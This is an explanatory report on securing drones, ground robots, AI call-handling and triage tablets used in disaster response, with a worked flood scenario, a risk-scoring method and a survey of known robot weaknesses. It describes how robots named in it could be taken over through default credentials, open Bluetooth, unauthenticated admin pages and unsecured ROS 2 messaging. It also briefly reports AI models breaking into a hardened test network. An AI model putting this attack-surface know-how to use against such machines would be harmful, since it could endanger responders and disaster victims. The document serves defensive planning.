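# Securing AI Systems and Robots Used in Disaster Response, and the Health Data They Handle

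## The robots and AI systems in use, and what makes them hard to secure

In the hours and days after a flood, storm, fire or building collapse, emergency services search for survivors, treat the injured and work out which roads and buildings people can still use. They now do much of that work with robots, meaning any remotely operated or autonomous machines, including drones. AI software analyses the robots' pictures, transcribes emergency calls and sorts some of the callers. Crews first used ground robots at a disaster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and first surveyed disaster damage with small drones after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Texas A&M, whose engineer Robin Murphy helped found the field.

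The market has grown large since then, and most products depend on the internet. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study by the research organisation RAND, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that American emergency managers could use. About 88 per cent are cloud services, which run on the company's computers and which responders open through a browser or an app. Hardware usually comes with a cloud platform too, so an agency that buys a drone also stores its pictures with the seller. Most of the products stop working when the connection fails, and 68 per cent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. The RAND team worked from public material, so its figures cover products on sale, which may differ from those agencies have.

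### What responders use now

Responders use drones to film and to map. A filming drone sends live video to its pilot and often to a dispatch room. A mapping drone flies back and forth over an area taking photographs, which software joins into one large picture, called an orthomosaic, where every pixel has a latitude and longitude.

The fastest growth is in "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone takes off from a rooftop dock when an emergency call comes in and a pilot at a desk watches the scene before any crew arrives. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave more than 1,000 US public safety agencies the necessary waivers between April 2025 and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976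 waivers in the previous seven years. A waiver allows an agency to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but it does not mean that a programme has started, as the drone news site DroneXL (2026) points out.

Dallas police run a drone-as-first-responder program in which pilots watch the dispatch system, choose calls and launch drones from eight docks on fire-station roofs. The drones have attended more than 2,000 incidents since May 2026, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities* describes other cities where the dispatch system can itself send a drone in response to a call, a licence-plate reader or a gunshot detector. For security, the link to the dispatch system matters more than the number of aircraft, because anyone who can alter what appears in that system can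 influence where the drones go.

Ground robots work where smoke, heat or weak floors keep people out. In a demonstration by the Seoul fire service in February 2026, a four-legged robot with a thermal camera walked through thick smoke and guided one person out with light and recorded speech. It then found an unconscious casualty and showed the crew where to go, according to the Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo's *소방관 옆 든든한 동료 될 ‘무인 소방로봇’* (2026). Global Times' *China’s first 1,000°C-resistant firefighting robot dog completes real-world testing* (2026) reports that a Chinese robot dog tested in Suzhou in November 2026 can work for ten minutes at 1,000°C and sends video over 5G. Both robots are of little use to a crew outside if the video feed fails.

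In emergency call centres, AI mostly handles language. Nashville has transcribed calls in real time since June 2024, and New Orleans uses live translation and transcription, according to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the city also lets an AI agent answer calls, but only when all human operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. If the caller says anything other than "yes", they go back in the queue for a human. The centre logs and records the call either way.

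Triage tablets replace the paper tags that medics use when sorting patients by urgency. A medic scans a patient's wristband, picks a category and enters injuries, vital signs and treatment. Jensen and colleagues found many AI products for spotting people from the air but few for the stage that connects rescue to triage. A county is therefore likely to run a general records app on ordinary tablets and rely on whatever security they already have.

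### CLARKE, the best-documented case

CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) is a damage-mapping system from Texas A&M. It uses a stitched drone map and known building outlines to give each building a damage label, from no damage to destroyed. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how it was built. People labelled 21,716 buildings in drone images from ten disasters, and the team trained models on six of the disasters and kept four for testing.

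Florida's response team used the system after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene, in about 18 minutes of computing time. The pictures took about a day to reach the researchers, who ran the model remotely and checked every result by hand before passing it on. The network caused that delay and also accounts for much of the security problem.

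An exercise on 19 May 2026 tested the whole chain with 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise*, report that assessing buildings and roads together took an average of 3.5 minutes per map. They judge the building assessment mature and the road assessment not yet fit for use. The "mature" rating calls for some caution, because they built the system themselves and only 31 of the 320 buildings in the exercise had any damage. The exercise is better evidence that responders can run the workflow than that the model assesses damage correctly. Adoption is moving ahead regardless, and Texas A&M (2026) reports that it had trained 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico by November 2026.

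### One frame and one record, from field to command post

In this fictional example, a county's river floods overnight. The county has two drones, one four-legged robot, a damage-mapping model like CLARKE, twelve triage tablets and, by evening, 300 patients. At ten past two, a drone photographs a flooded street, and a few hundred metres away a medic tags a man with a head injury. The table traces the photograph and the man's triage record.

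| Data | Where it sits | How it travels on | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, live copy | Drone | Control link, the radio connection that also carries the pilot's commands | Key that pairs drone and controller |
| Frame, live copy | Pilot's controller | Field Wi-Fi, then satellite terminal | Pilot's account with the drone maker |
| Frame, live copy | Drone maker's cloud server | Internet, to a command-post screen | Viewing login for the command post |
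| Frame, saved copy | Memory card in the drone | A person carries it | Nothing, if the card lacks encryption |
| Frame, saved copy | Laptop that stitches the map | Field Wi-Fi, then satellite terminal | Laptop password and upload account |
| Frame, saved copy | Data manager's computer, which runs the damage model | Command-post network | Data manager's account |
| Frame, saved copy | Shared folder at the command post | Staff open or copy it | Any command-post account |
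| Patient record | Medic's tablet | Field Wi-Fi | Tablet PIN and medic's account |
| Patient record | Field server in a vehicle | Satellite terminal | Administrator's account |
| Patient record | County records service in the cloud | Internet, to the command post and hospital | Staff accounts at both |

Separate companies supply the video and medical record systems, but both use the same field Wi-Fi and satellite terminal, so a fault or compromise there affects both. People whom the county may never have listed as users of any system also handle the saved video frame.

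In Florida in 2024, drone teams relied on Starlink satellite terminals and FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*). During Hurricane Helene, someone physically carried one finished map to the emergency managers. In Pennsylvania, researchers had to use a web browser to download 456 gigabytes of images, taken from a crewed aircraft, from a cloud sharing service. In the 2026 exercise, uploading a map took around an hour even with the networks intact.

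In that exercise, finished maps went into a common store that potentially anyone in the command structure could open. The pilots, the data manager and the emergency managers usually had no direct contact with one another, so the data manager worked from files alone, without details of the flights. If someone had swapped a file on the way, the recipients would not have been well placed to notice.

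### What security protects, and the basic terms

Security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, so the head-injury patient's name stays among those treating him. Integrity means that data and commands are true to their source and nobody has altered them without permission, so a blood type entered as O stays O. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. Attacks already disrupt the availability of emergency services. In a survey of 911 centres, nine per cent of respondents had suffered a flood of calls meant to block the lines or some other cyberattack, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff.

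A compromise, or "hacking" in everyday language, happens when someone reads, changes, controls or disables a system without permission. It can damage any of the three properties. Spoofing damages correctness by sending false signals, messages or identities that a system accepts as real, such as a false satellite position that leads a drone to the wrong side of a river. Jamming damages availability by drowning out a radio signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing can be harder to notice in the field, because a pilot usually notices a dead link but may not notice a false position.

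Authentication is the check that a person, device or message is what it claims to be. Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of the right key can read it. Message signing attaches a code, made with a secret key, that lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Encryption alone does not establish who sent a command, although buyers often assume that a product advertised as "encrypted" has all three protections. Anyone who intercepts a signed message can read it unless the sender also encrypts it. Neither encryption nor signing gets a message through jamming. None of the three helps much if a thief picks up an unlocked tablet, because the tablet will sign and encrypt any false records the thief enters.

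### What a disaster changes

Ordinary office security assumes a working network, known staff and known equipment. A disaster takes these away, often on the same day.

Disasters can cut the network connections that security checks depend on. When Super Typhoon Sinlaku hit the Northern Mariana Islands in 2026, internet and mobile service failed. Drone crews gathered about a terabyte of images and an AI system assessed 4,135 homes within ten days of landfall, according to a press release from FlyGuys (2026), the company that supplied the pilots. Without a network, a system cannot check a password against a central server, receive notice that an account has been cancelled, or send its logs to anyone who might spot an intruder. People switch to memory cards and hard drives, which bypass those checks. Limited bandwidth can also make data unreliable without an attack. After Hurricane Helene, one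 team shrank a map to send it faster, and the model's labels were so unreliable that the researchers withheld them.

Much of the equipment belongs to someone else. In Florida in 2024, one university flew the drones and another ran the model. The 2026 exercise used three types of drone from three manufacturers. In the invented county, the second drone is on loan from a neighbour and still has the neighbour's accounts on it, so its video goes to the neighbour's cloud storage until someone notices.

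DroneXL reports that volunteer fire departments and nonprofit rescue teams typically do not qualify for the waiver that public agencies get, and need a near-equivalent under different rules. The command post may therefore be working with volunteer and contract pilots who have different paperwork, fly their own aircraft and have not worked with the county before. These pilots need accounts within minutes, and the accounts are easy to forget when the pilots go home.

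Shared passwords are almost inevitable. When thirty medics on rotating shifts share twelve tablets (again, invented figures), somebody tapes the same login to the back of each one. This works, but the log then shows only that "triage1" opened a record, not which medic did, and the county cannot shut out one lost tablet without changing the login on the other eleven.

Tired people have to run these systems, so a security plan is weak where it depends on somebody reading a warning carefully at four in the morning. In their account of the two hurricanes, Manzini and colleagues report that during Debby the drone operation could call on only one mapping specialist at the emergency operations centre, who was soon overloaded. According to CISA, supervisors in north central Texas were testing software that flags call-takers who have handled several tragic calls.

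Finally, disaster victims often cannot protect their own interests. An unconscious patient cannot agree to a photograph, refuse to have his record shared, or point out that he is wearing someone else's wristband. A family stranded on a roof cannot consent to a drone filming them. Patients' objections are one of the safeguards in a clinic, but in a disaster the people who set up the system have to decide beforehand what it will collect and who will see it.

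### When a protection delays care

Security measures take time, which delays care during triage. Suppose the county's 12 tablets lock after a short idle period and a medic in wet gloves needs 40 seconds to type the password. If medics open each of the 300 records three times, logging in takes 300 × 3 × 40 seconds, which is ten hours of staff time, or 50 minutes per tablet. A badge that unlocks the tablet in five seconds cuts the total to 75 minutes, or just over six minutes per tablet. The badge may be somewhat easier to steal than a memorised password, but it is still probably safer, because medics who lose 50 minutes to typing passwords are likely to tape the password to the tablet.

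Averages do not show the worse case, in which a medic cannot open a record that lists a patient's drug allergy. Hospitals have long handled this with emergency override, or break-glass access, which lets a clinician open a record she could not normally see and logs who opened it and when. Robots need a similar balance between security and access. A drone that must confirm its licence online before takeoff is secure but cannot fly in a county without internet, while one that obeys any command can be taken over by someone with a stronger transmitter.

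So each system needs a rule, set before the flood, for what happens when a check fails. The New Orleans call agent is a decent example. When it does not hear a clear "yes", it transfers the caller to a human, so a mistake takes up some of an operator's time and makes the caller wait longer. The same approach on the county's tablets would let a medic with a badge open the last saved copy of a patient's record without a network. Exporting all 300 records at once could require two people and wait until morning, since no patient's treatment depends on it.

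## Deciding which attacks to prepare for

A county won't have time to fix every weak point in its flood response, so it has to decide which to deal with first. In *A Review of Cyber Threats and Defence Approaches in Emergency Management*, Loukas, Gan and Vuong (2013) described this as weighing the likelihood and impact of an attack against how much a defence would slow responders down and make access harder. They called working out how much security is reasonable in a given emergency a "grand challenge", partly because the planning software of the time ignored computer failures. A county can still make a rough assessment on paper with the people who will use the equipment.

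### Five steps on a sheet of paper

Planners list what needs protecting, who might attack it, and how they could get in, then judge the harm each attack could do and choose the cheapest control for each threat.

The tasks that matter are easier to list than the devices that matter. The county in the flood example has to find people on roofs, keep each record with the right patient, tell commanders which roads are open and keep 300 people's health data private. Tracing each task back to the equipment it needs shows which items several tasks share. Losing the satellite terminal interrupts the maps, the live video and the patient records together, whereas losing one of twelve tablets is an inconvenience.

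Attackers choose different targets depending on what they want. Extortion gangs want payment, so they aim at systems an organisation cannot work without, which in a county usually means office computers and records. A state is probably more interested in the drones' maker, or in the bridges and power stations the drones film, than in one county's flood. Insiders have access or knowledge that others lack. Loukas and colleagues report that in 1992 a disgruntled former Chevron employee disabled the company's computerised emergency alert system, and the authorities were late to warn the public about a chemical release.

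Curious outsiders can gain extensive access to robots without meaning any harm. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to drive a robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller when he found that he could control about 6,700 of them around the world and watch their live video. He reported the flaw to the manufacturer, DJI, which is better known for its drones (SlashGear, *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*).

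Planners easily forget attacks that have no chosen target, so the list needs an entry for them too. Much malicious software spreads to whatever computer it can reach. Loukas and colleagues mention a virus of this kind that disabled air traffic control systems in Alaska in 2006.

To find how an attacker could get in, the county can go through its table of where one photograph and one patient record travel, and ask who else could reach each place. An attacker might use the radio link, the field Wi-Fi or the drone maker's cloud account, pick up a memory card, or talk a tired volunteer into giving them a password. Loukas and colleagues expected this kind of trickery to work well in an emergency, because responders are short of time and unfamiliar with computer security. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ESET found Android malware that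 streams a phone's screen to its operators without the usual permission request and recording icon. On an Android triage tablet, that screen would show health data.

The harm from an attack is best judged by its effect on people. Evangelos Markatos, a professor at the University of Crete, told Help Net Security that hospitals must put availability and integrity first, because downtime or altered records can harm patients. During a flood, a wrong blood type in a patient's record is therefore worse than a leaked one, although the leak may trouble the patient for years. A researcher at the security firm IOActive (2026) observed that a flaw in a robot can hurt the person standing next to it, whereas a flaw in a web application leaks data.

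Loukas and colleagues also wanted planners to measure harm in casualties rather than in failed computers. They cited a simulated building evacuation in which Erol Gelenbe's team tracked how many people got out, and in what health, as the number of malicious devices on the rescue network rose. Even one attacker had a significant effect when the evacuation depended heavily on communications.

Inexpensive controls can reduce risk considerably. According to a RAND paper on robots and advanced AI, existing good practice for machines that combine software and moving parts could mitigate most of the risks if people applied it properly. The review by Loukas and colleagues describes an example from the Red Cross. Its engineers keep a master copy of the operating system and software that disaster teams need, update it all year, and load it onto laptops just before deployment, so nobody has to install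 updates over a satellite link in the field.

A control can also be too slow. One early system for wireless medical sensors took up to 34 seconds to generate a single encryption key, which the reviewers thought might be too long in a real emergency.

### What has happened to emergency systems so far

Likelihood is the hardest part to judge, and the early research gives only limited help. In *On potential security threats against rescue robotic systems*, Bonaci and Chizeck (2012) asked what would happen if someone took over a rescue robot and turned it into a weapon. They considered which kinds of attack might occur and how each would affect a rescue. They also introduced the idea of telerobotic security, meaning security for robots that a person operates from a distance, and proposed ways to protect rescue systems against one likely attack. Their paper covers what an attacker could do, but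 planners also need to know how often such attacks happen.

Loukas and colleagues reviewed a much wider range of systems the following year, from text-message alerts and radios to satellite links, sensors, databases and vehicles. The compromised drones in their review were all military. In 2009 militants in Iraq used cheap off-the-shelf software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. In 2011 a virus recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predators and Reapers, and Iranian television showed a captured American drone that it said the army had hijacked electronically. For civilian aircraft the reviewers had to rely on experiments, such as a Purdue University simulation in which a false satellite position led a drone off course in a way the operator might not notice.

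Their review describes no malicious takeover of a robot during a disaster response, but it is thirteen years old, and there may have been cases since. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes takeovers of a humanoid robot and of household vacuum cleaners, all carried out by security researchers testing machines in their possession. These tests are good evidence that takeovers work, but they give little idea of how often criminals would attempt one during a disaster.

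Malware infections and attacks on ordinary computers and networks are much better documented. At the Evans Road Fire in North Carolina in 2008, responders connected to the internet through a satellite link supplied by Cisco. A firefighter connected a laptop already infected with malware, which began scanning for other machines and quickly overwhelmed the link. Loukas and colleagues called this one of the very few security breaches known to have affected a real emergency operation. Cisco then began filtering the traffic that each local network sent to the satellite and checking who was using the link, though Loukas and colleagues doubted that this would stop a deliberate attack.

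Other cases also involved ordinary software and databases. They include the cyberattacks that 911 centres reported in the EMS1 survey; the 2025 attack on CodeRED, which sends out counties' emergency alerts; and the losses of survivors' data at FEMA, the US federal disaster agency.

Part of the difference is probably real. Office systems are exposed to the internet all year and gangs know how to make money from them, while a rescue robot may be switched on for a few hours in a place that is hard to reach. But part of it may be that attacks on robots are harder to notice. Everybody knows within minutes when a records system locks up, but a drone that drops into a river during a storm looks like an accident, and the crew has no time to investigate. The county should therefore give office systems the higher likelihood score but still score robots above zero.

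Research has also lagged behind the incidents. Loukas and colleagues found that work on emergency wireless networks dealt almost entirely with privacy and checking users' identities, and very little with keeping the networks running. Yet the laptop at Evans Road cut off the responders' connection, and there is no record that it stole anything from them.

### Why counts of flaws do not measure attacks

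Because few attacks on robots have been recorded, planners may turn to counts of known security flaws instead, and a large new count is now available. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they rely on. The security firm VicOne, which offers safety testing to robot makers, helped build it. Modern Robotics reported the first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

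An attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws, or 79 per cent, over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Eight require someone to touch the hardware, and the other 229 presumably need some existing access to the machine, such as an account. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker on the network could exploit 167 without a login or a mistake by the user. A fix was confirmed for 127 of the 255, or about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had proved such attacks.

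These figures are useful for tracing the routes an attack could take. A guard beside the robot dog does little to stop an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network, so the county should give its robots their own network. Installing every update will not be enough, because 128 robot flaws have no confirmed fix.

Lists of known robot flaws are a poor guide to which attacks are likely. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) defines flaws as potential points of attack. Whether anyone uses one depends on who can reach the robot and what they would gain, which a severity rating does not settle. One flaw in the software of a factory robot scored 9.8 out of 10, but CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it when it was disclosed, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*.

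The number of known flaws also rises when people search more thoroughly. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to search ten pieces of networking software found in medical and industrial devices. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown, after about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of checking. Comparable work by hand in an earlier project took about nine months. The flaws already existed, so finding them does not mean that attacks on these devices have increased.

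Lists also miss many flaws. Forescout's system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws used to test it. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum post by the makers of the earlier collection, says that many robot flaws never reach the official public lists. A robot with no listed flaws may be secure, or nobody may have examined it.

Counts of incidents are far smaller. VicOne says it tracked more than 20 public security incidents and flaw disclosures involving AI-driven machines over 18 months. That figure mixes attacks with researchers' findings and leaves out attacks that victims kept quiet or never noticed. Better numbers may come from Europe, where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, as the security company Exein notes.

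### Ranking six threats to the flood response

In this invented example, the county's planners estimate each threat's likelihood from 1 (nobody expects it during this flood) to 5 (almost certain) and its harm from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (could cost lives), then multiply the two scores. The tablets have SIM cards, so they can reach the county records service without the satellite terminal while the mobile network works. The planners therefore score each threat twice, once with the mobile network working and once with it down.

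| Threat | Network working | Network down | Cheapest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extortion gang locks the county records service | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 3 = 12 | A separate offline copy of the records |
| Someone picks up an unlocked tablet | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Quick automatic locking, with a badge to unlock |
| A former volunteer uses an old account | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Accounts that expire after 24 hours unless renewed |
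| An infected laptop swamps the satellite link | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Separate visitor Wi-Fi with a traffic limit |
| A stranger takes over a robot | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Updates and new passwords before the flood season |
| Someone jams a drone's control link | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A test of the drone's automatic return before flights |

When the mobile network is working, the planners rank the extortion gang first and the infected laptop fourth. The laptop ranks lower because the tablets have another way to reach the records. When the network fails, the laptop moves to first. Every team then depends on the satellite terminal, so losing it cuts off the field from the hospital. An infected machine is also more likely to connect, because visiting crews who would have used their phones' connections join the field Wi-Fi instead. The planners have the Evans Road Fire as a precedent.

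The unlocked tablet becomes more serious because the county cannot lock or wipe it remotely once it leaves the field Wi-Fi. It also holds more records, since medics need saved copies when they work without a network. The score for jamming doubles because people stranded in their houses can no longer phone for help, so the drones may be the only way to find them. The gang drops to third place because the medics are already working from the field server, so losing the county's online service disrupts them less, though it would still affect the hospital. The robot takeover keeps the same score because the drones' radio links to their pilots do not use the mobile network.

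The choice of defenses should depend on how much each one lowers an attack's score and what it takes in time and money, not just on how high the score is. Suppose the visitor Wi-Fi takes a technician one hour to set up and reduces the harm rating for an infected laptop from 5 to 2. The score falls from 20 to 8, a drop of 12 points for one hour of work. Fitting both drones with radios that resist jamming might take 40 hours of buying, installing and retraining, and reduce the harm rating from 4 to 2. That lowers the score by 4 points, or a tenth of a point per hour. The technician should set up the Wi-Fi first, and the radios can wait for next year's budget.

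A known weakness of multiplying scores is that a rare catastrophe and a constant nuisance can get the same total. The robot takeover scores 5, the same as a nuisance that happened in every flood, though a drone flown into a crowd is plainly worse. A sensible extra rule is to apply the easiest control for any threat with a harm score of 5, whatever its total. For the robots, that means a few hours of updates and password changes before the season starts.

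The likelihood scores are guesses, and the one for robot takeover has the least evidence behind it. Raising that score from 1 to 2 doubles the threat's total to 10 and moves it from fifth place to third while the mobile network is working. The planners can check each guess by moving it up or down a point and seeing whether they would still buy the same controls. With the network down, lowering the infected laptop's likelihood from 4 to 3 gives it 15 points, just behind the tablet's 16, but the county would still set up the visitor Wi-Fi and the badge locks first.

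The guesses also go out of date. Forescout's whole search cost at most about $2,300 in AI fees, although building the system took extra work. Attackers could use the same approach. Help Net Security reported that in December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after AI models broke into a test network that the UK's AI Security Institute had hardened. A county that gave an attack a low score because it took rare skill should review that score before each flood season.

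Finally, the planners should print both rankings and name the person who decides when to switch from one to the other. When the mobile network fails, that person should first move every visiting laptop onto the limited Wi-Fi, before one of them overloads the satellite link.

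## Choosing robots and closing their known weaknesses

The county's planners set aside a few hours before the flood season to guard against attackers taking control of their robots. Researchers keep finding the same few faults in robots, so the planners should check default passwords, wireless setup, the administration page, cloud accounts, the software that links the robot's parts, updates, and the maker's record of repairs. A technician can test the first three with the robot on a table. Only the maker can answer questions about updates and repairs, and a buyer has the best chance of getting those answers in writing before paying.

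### Passwords and wireless setup

Anyone who owns the same model of robot, or finds its manual online, may know the default password set at the factory. The county should change the password on the day a new or borrowed robot arrives, and again whenever a robot it has lent out comes back.

Some robots also have login details built into their software that the owner cannot see or change. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found such details in a robot lawnmower, identical in every machine of that make. The maker had also left the factory password on its central server. Together, the two faults would have let a stranger send commands to every lawnmower connected to that server, at least 267 in total.

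*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey based on public documents and reported flaws, reports that each of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots has its own cryptographic keys, while those from the Chinese maker Unitree have used the same login details across the fleet. A buyer can ask the maker what a thief could get into after taking one robot apart. The answer should be only that robot.

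Many robots have no screen or keyboard, so the owner connects a phone over Bluetooth to tell the robot which Wi-Fi network to join. This setup is insecure if the robot still accepts connections from unfamiliar phones afterwards. A window-cleaning robot in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted commands from any phone in range, including ones to run its motors or erase its settings. The maker of its Bluetooth chip gives a range of up to about 70 metres, which could cover everyone queuing at an evacuation centre.

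Unitree's G1 EDU, a humanoid robot, had a more complicated weakness of this type. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws that each let an attacker take full control of the computer that moves the robot. One required the attacker to start within Bluetooth range, and the other required them to be on the same network as the robot. The Bluetooth attack also depended on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key material to any customer with a valid account, without checking that the customer owned the robot.

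Unitree corrected the ownership check on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. Laflamme says the change stops the attack as he demonstrated it. Someone whose account is linked to the robot, or who already has the key, could still use that route, and this might include a former owner or a volunteer from last year's flood. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed which software version fixes the robot itself.

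The earlier UniPwn research is closer to the county's case because it covered Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 as well as two humanoids. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes how Bluetooth flaws in these robots also gave attackers full control, and how an attack could spread from one robot to others nearby.

The county should finish wireless setup indoors before the season, switch Bluetooth off if the robot allows it, and then try to connect to the robot with a phone that has never paired with it. If the phone connects, the robot fails the test. A robot that fails and can't have its Bluetooth switched off is a poor choice for a shelter or a crowded street, though it may be worth sending into an empty building.

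### The administration page

Many ground robots have an administration page that the operator opens in a browser to change settings and sometimes to drive the robot. If the page doesn't require a login, anyone who can open it can control the robot.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics, had this fault. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, walk it around, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. A second person could connect while the operator was working, see the video and partly control the robot without the operator noticing. The robot and the app also did not cryptographically check each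 other's messages, so someone on the network could disconnect the operator and prevent her from reconnecting.

INCIBE rated the flaws 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10, recorded no attacks that used them, and reported no fix at that date. Anyone who owns or plans to buy a Vision 60 should ask the manufacturer which version fixes all three.

Until then, the Wi-Fi password has to substitute for the missing login. A long, unique password on a network that only the controller can join keeps out passers-by. It doesn't keep out a volunteer who already knows it, so the county has to change it after every deployment. An intruder could cause physical harm, because a moving robot can hit people hard. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

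To test a robot, the technician joins its Wi-Fi with a laptop that has never connected to it and opens the address in the manual. The robot fails if a camera picture or control button appears before a password prompt. The technician should then repeat the test while a colleague drives the robot. The robot should either refuse the second connection or show the driver that someone else has joined.

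### Cloud accounts

Cloud accounts are harder to check, because the weak point may be on the maker's servers, which the county has no right to inspect. DJI's Romo vacuum cleaner, though a consumer product, shows the risk. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal found he could control about 6,700 Romos and see floor plans of their owners' homes. SlashGear traces this to poor access controls on DJI's servers, which let a login meant for one vacuum work on thousands.

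DJI released updates and said it had been working on a fix before the story came out. Some problems remained at the time, including a way to watch the video without the security PIN. DJI also confirmed paying a researcher a reward, and Azdoufal was reportedly notified of a $30,000 reward. This does not show that DJI's drones had the same fault, but an agency that keeps its drone video on a manufacturer's server depends on the same sort of check and would probably learn of a failure from the news.

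The county can limit what a failure would expose. It should register its robots to an account that belongs to the county, because it could lose access to a pilot's personal account when the pilot leaves. The neighbour has to release the borrowed drone from its own account before the drone flies. The technician should then test whether the robot works without an internet connection. If it does, the county can run it offline during a flood.

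Disconnecting a robot may take more than switching off the Wi-Fi. The lawnmower had its own mobile data modem, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for the owner to turn the modem off. The lawnmower also reported its position every 30 seconds without encryption. Some Unitree robots stayed constantly connected to the company's servers through a service called CloudSail, which Sabouri describes as a possible entry point that operators might not know about. A flaw in that service could give anyone with the right key full remote control of the company's Go1 robot dog. Buyers should ask whether a robot contains a SIM card or any other connection of its own.

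### The software between the robot's parts

A robot may run one program to read the camera, another to plan the route and a third to move the legs. Many makers connect these programs with ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a free set of tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. ROS 2 usually passes messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a standard that lets programs find one another on a network and exchange messages under named topics, such as "speed" or "camera". Any program can publish or subscribe to a topic.

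This lets engineers plug in a new sensor and have the other parts find it. In the usual configuration, however, nothing checks who is publishing. If the robot's internal messages reach its Wi-Fi, a stranger with a laptop can read the camera topic or publish a speed command, and the legs will respond as they would to a genuine one.

A set of tools called SROS2 turns on the optional security features of DDS for ROS 2. Each program then gets its own key and certificate. The programs authenticate one another, encrypt their messages and follow a signed file that lists which topics each may use. This improves security, but Mayoral-Vilches, who led the work on SROS2, and colleagues cite two studies that found limits. Deng and colleagues found weaknesses in the design of SROS2 in 2022. Sakib and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who steals the stored keys through tampered software can interfere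 with the control of a self-driving vehicle.

A robot can fail this check if the maker left the security features off, switched them on in a permissive mode that still lets programs without a certificate join, or used the same keys in every robot of the model. With shared keys, a thief who steals one robot has the keys to all of them. An engineer with ROS 2 on a laptop can join the robot's Wi-Fi and see whether any topics appear. If they do, the county should ask the maker to keep the robot's internal messages off the wireless network.

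The maker should switch on the security features and test the robot while it is walking. The county should not switch them on by itself in the week before a flood, because encryption takes processing time and a legged robot has little to spare. According to Sabouri, a 50-millisecond delay in communications can make a legged robot miss a step on the stairs.

The choice of robot model matters a good deal. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) lists 39 known attacks on humanoid robots and 35 defences, and scores three robots, including the G1 EDU, on how well their defences cover the attacks. The scores range from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. The weights used in the scoring are partly a matter of judgement, so a difference of a few points means little, but a gap of 40 points probably reflects a real difference in protection. About a third of the research reviewed in the paper deals with ROS and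 DDS, which makes them some of the better-studied parts of a robot.

### Updates and the maker's record

A robot should install an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, which works like message signing. Without that check, anyone who can send the robot a file can replace the software that runs it. The powered exoskeleton that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage, but someone who alters the file can calculate a new one. The window cleaner accepted unsigned update data and fetched it over an unencrypted connection.

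A county could rarely tell from outside whether a robot accepts unsigned updates or older versions with known flaws, and testing for this with a doctored update could ruin the robot. The purchase contract should therefore state that the robot refuses both. Signing the commands sent to a drone is a separate feature, so the contract should mention it too.

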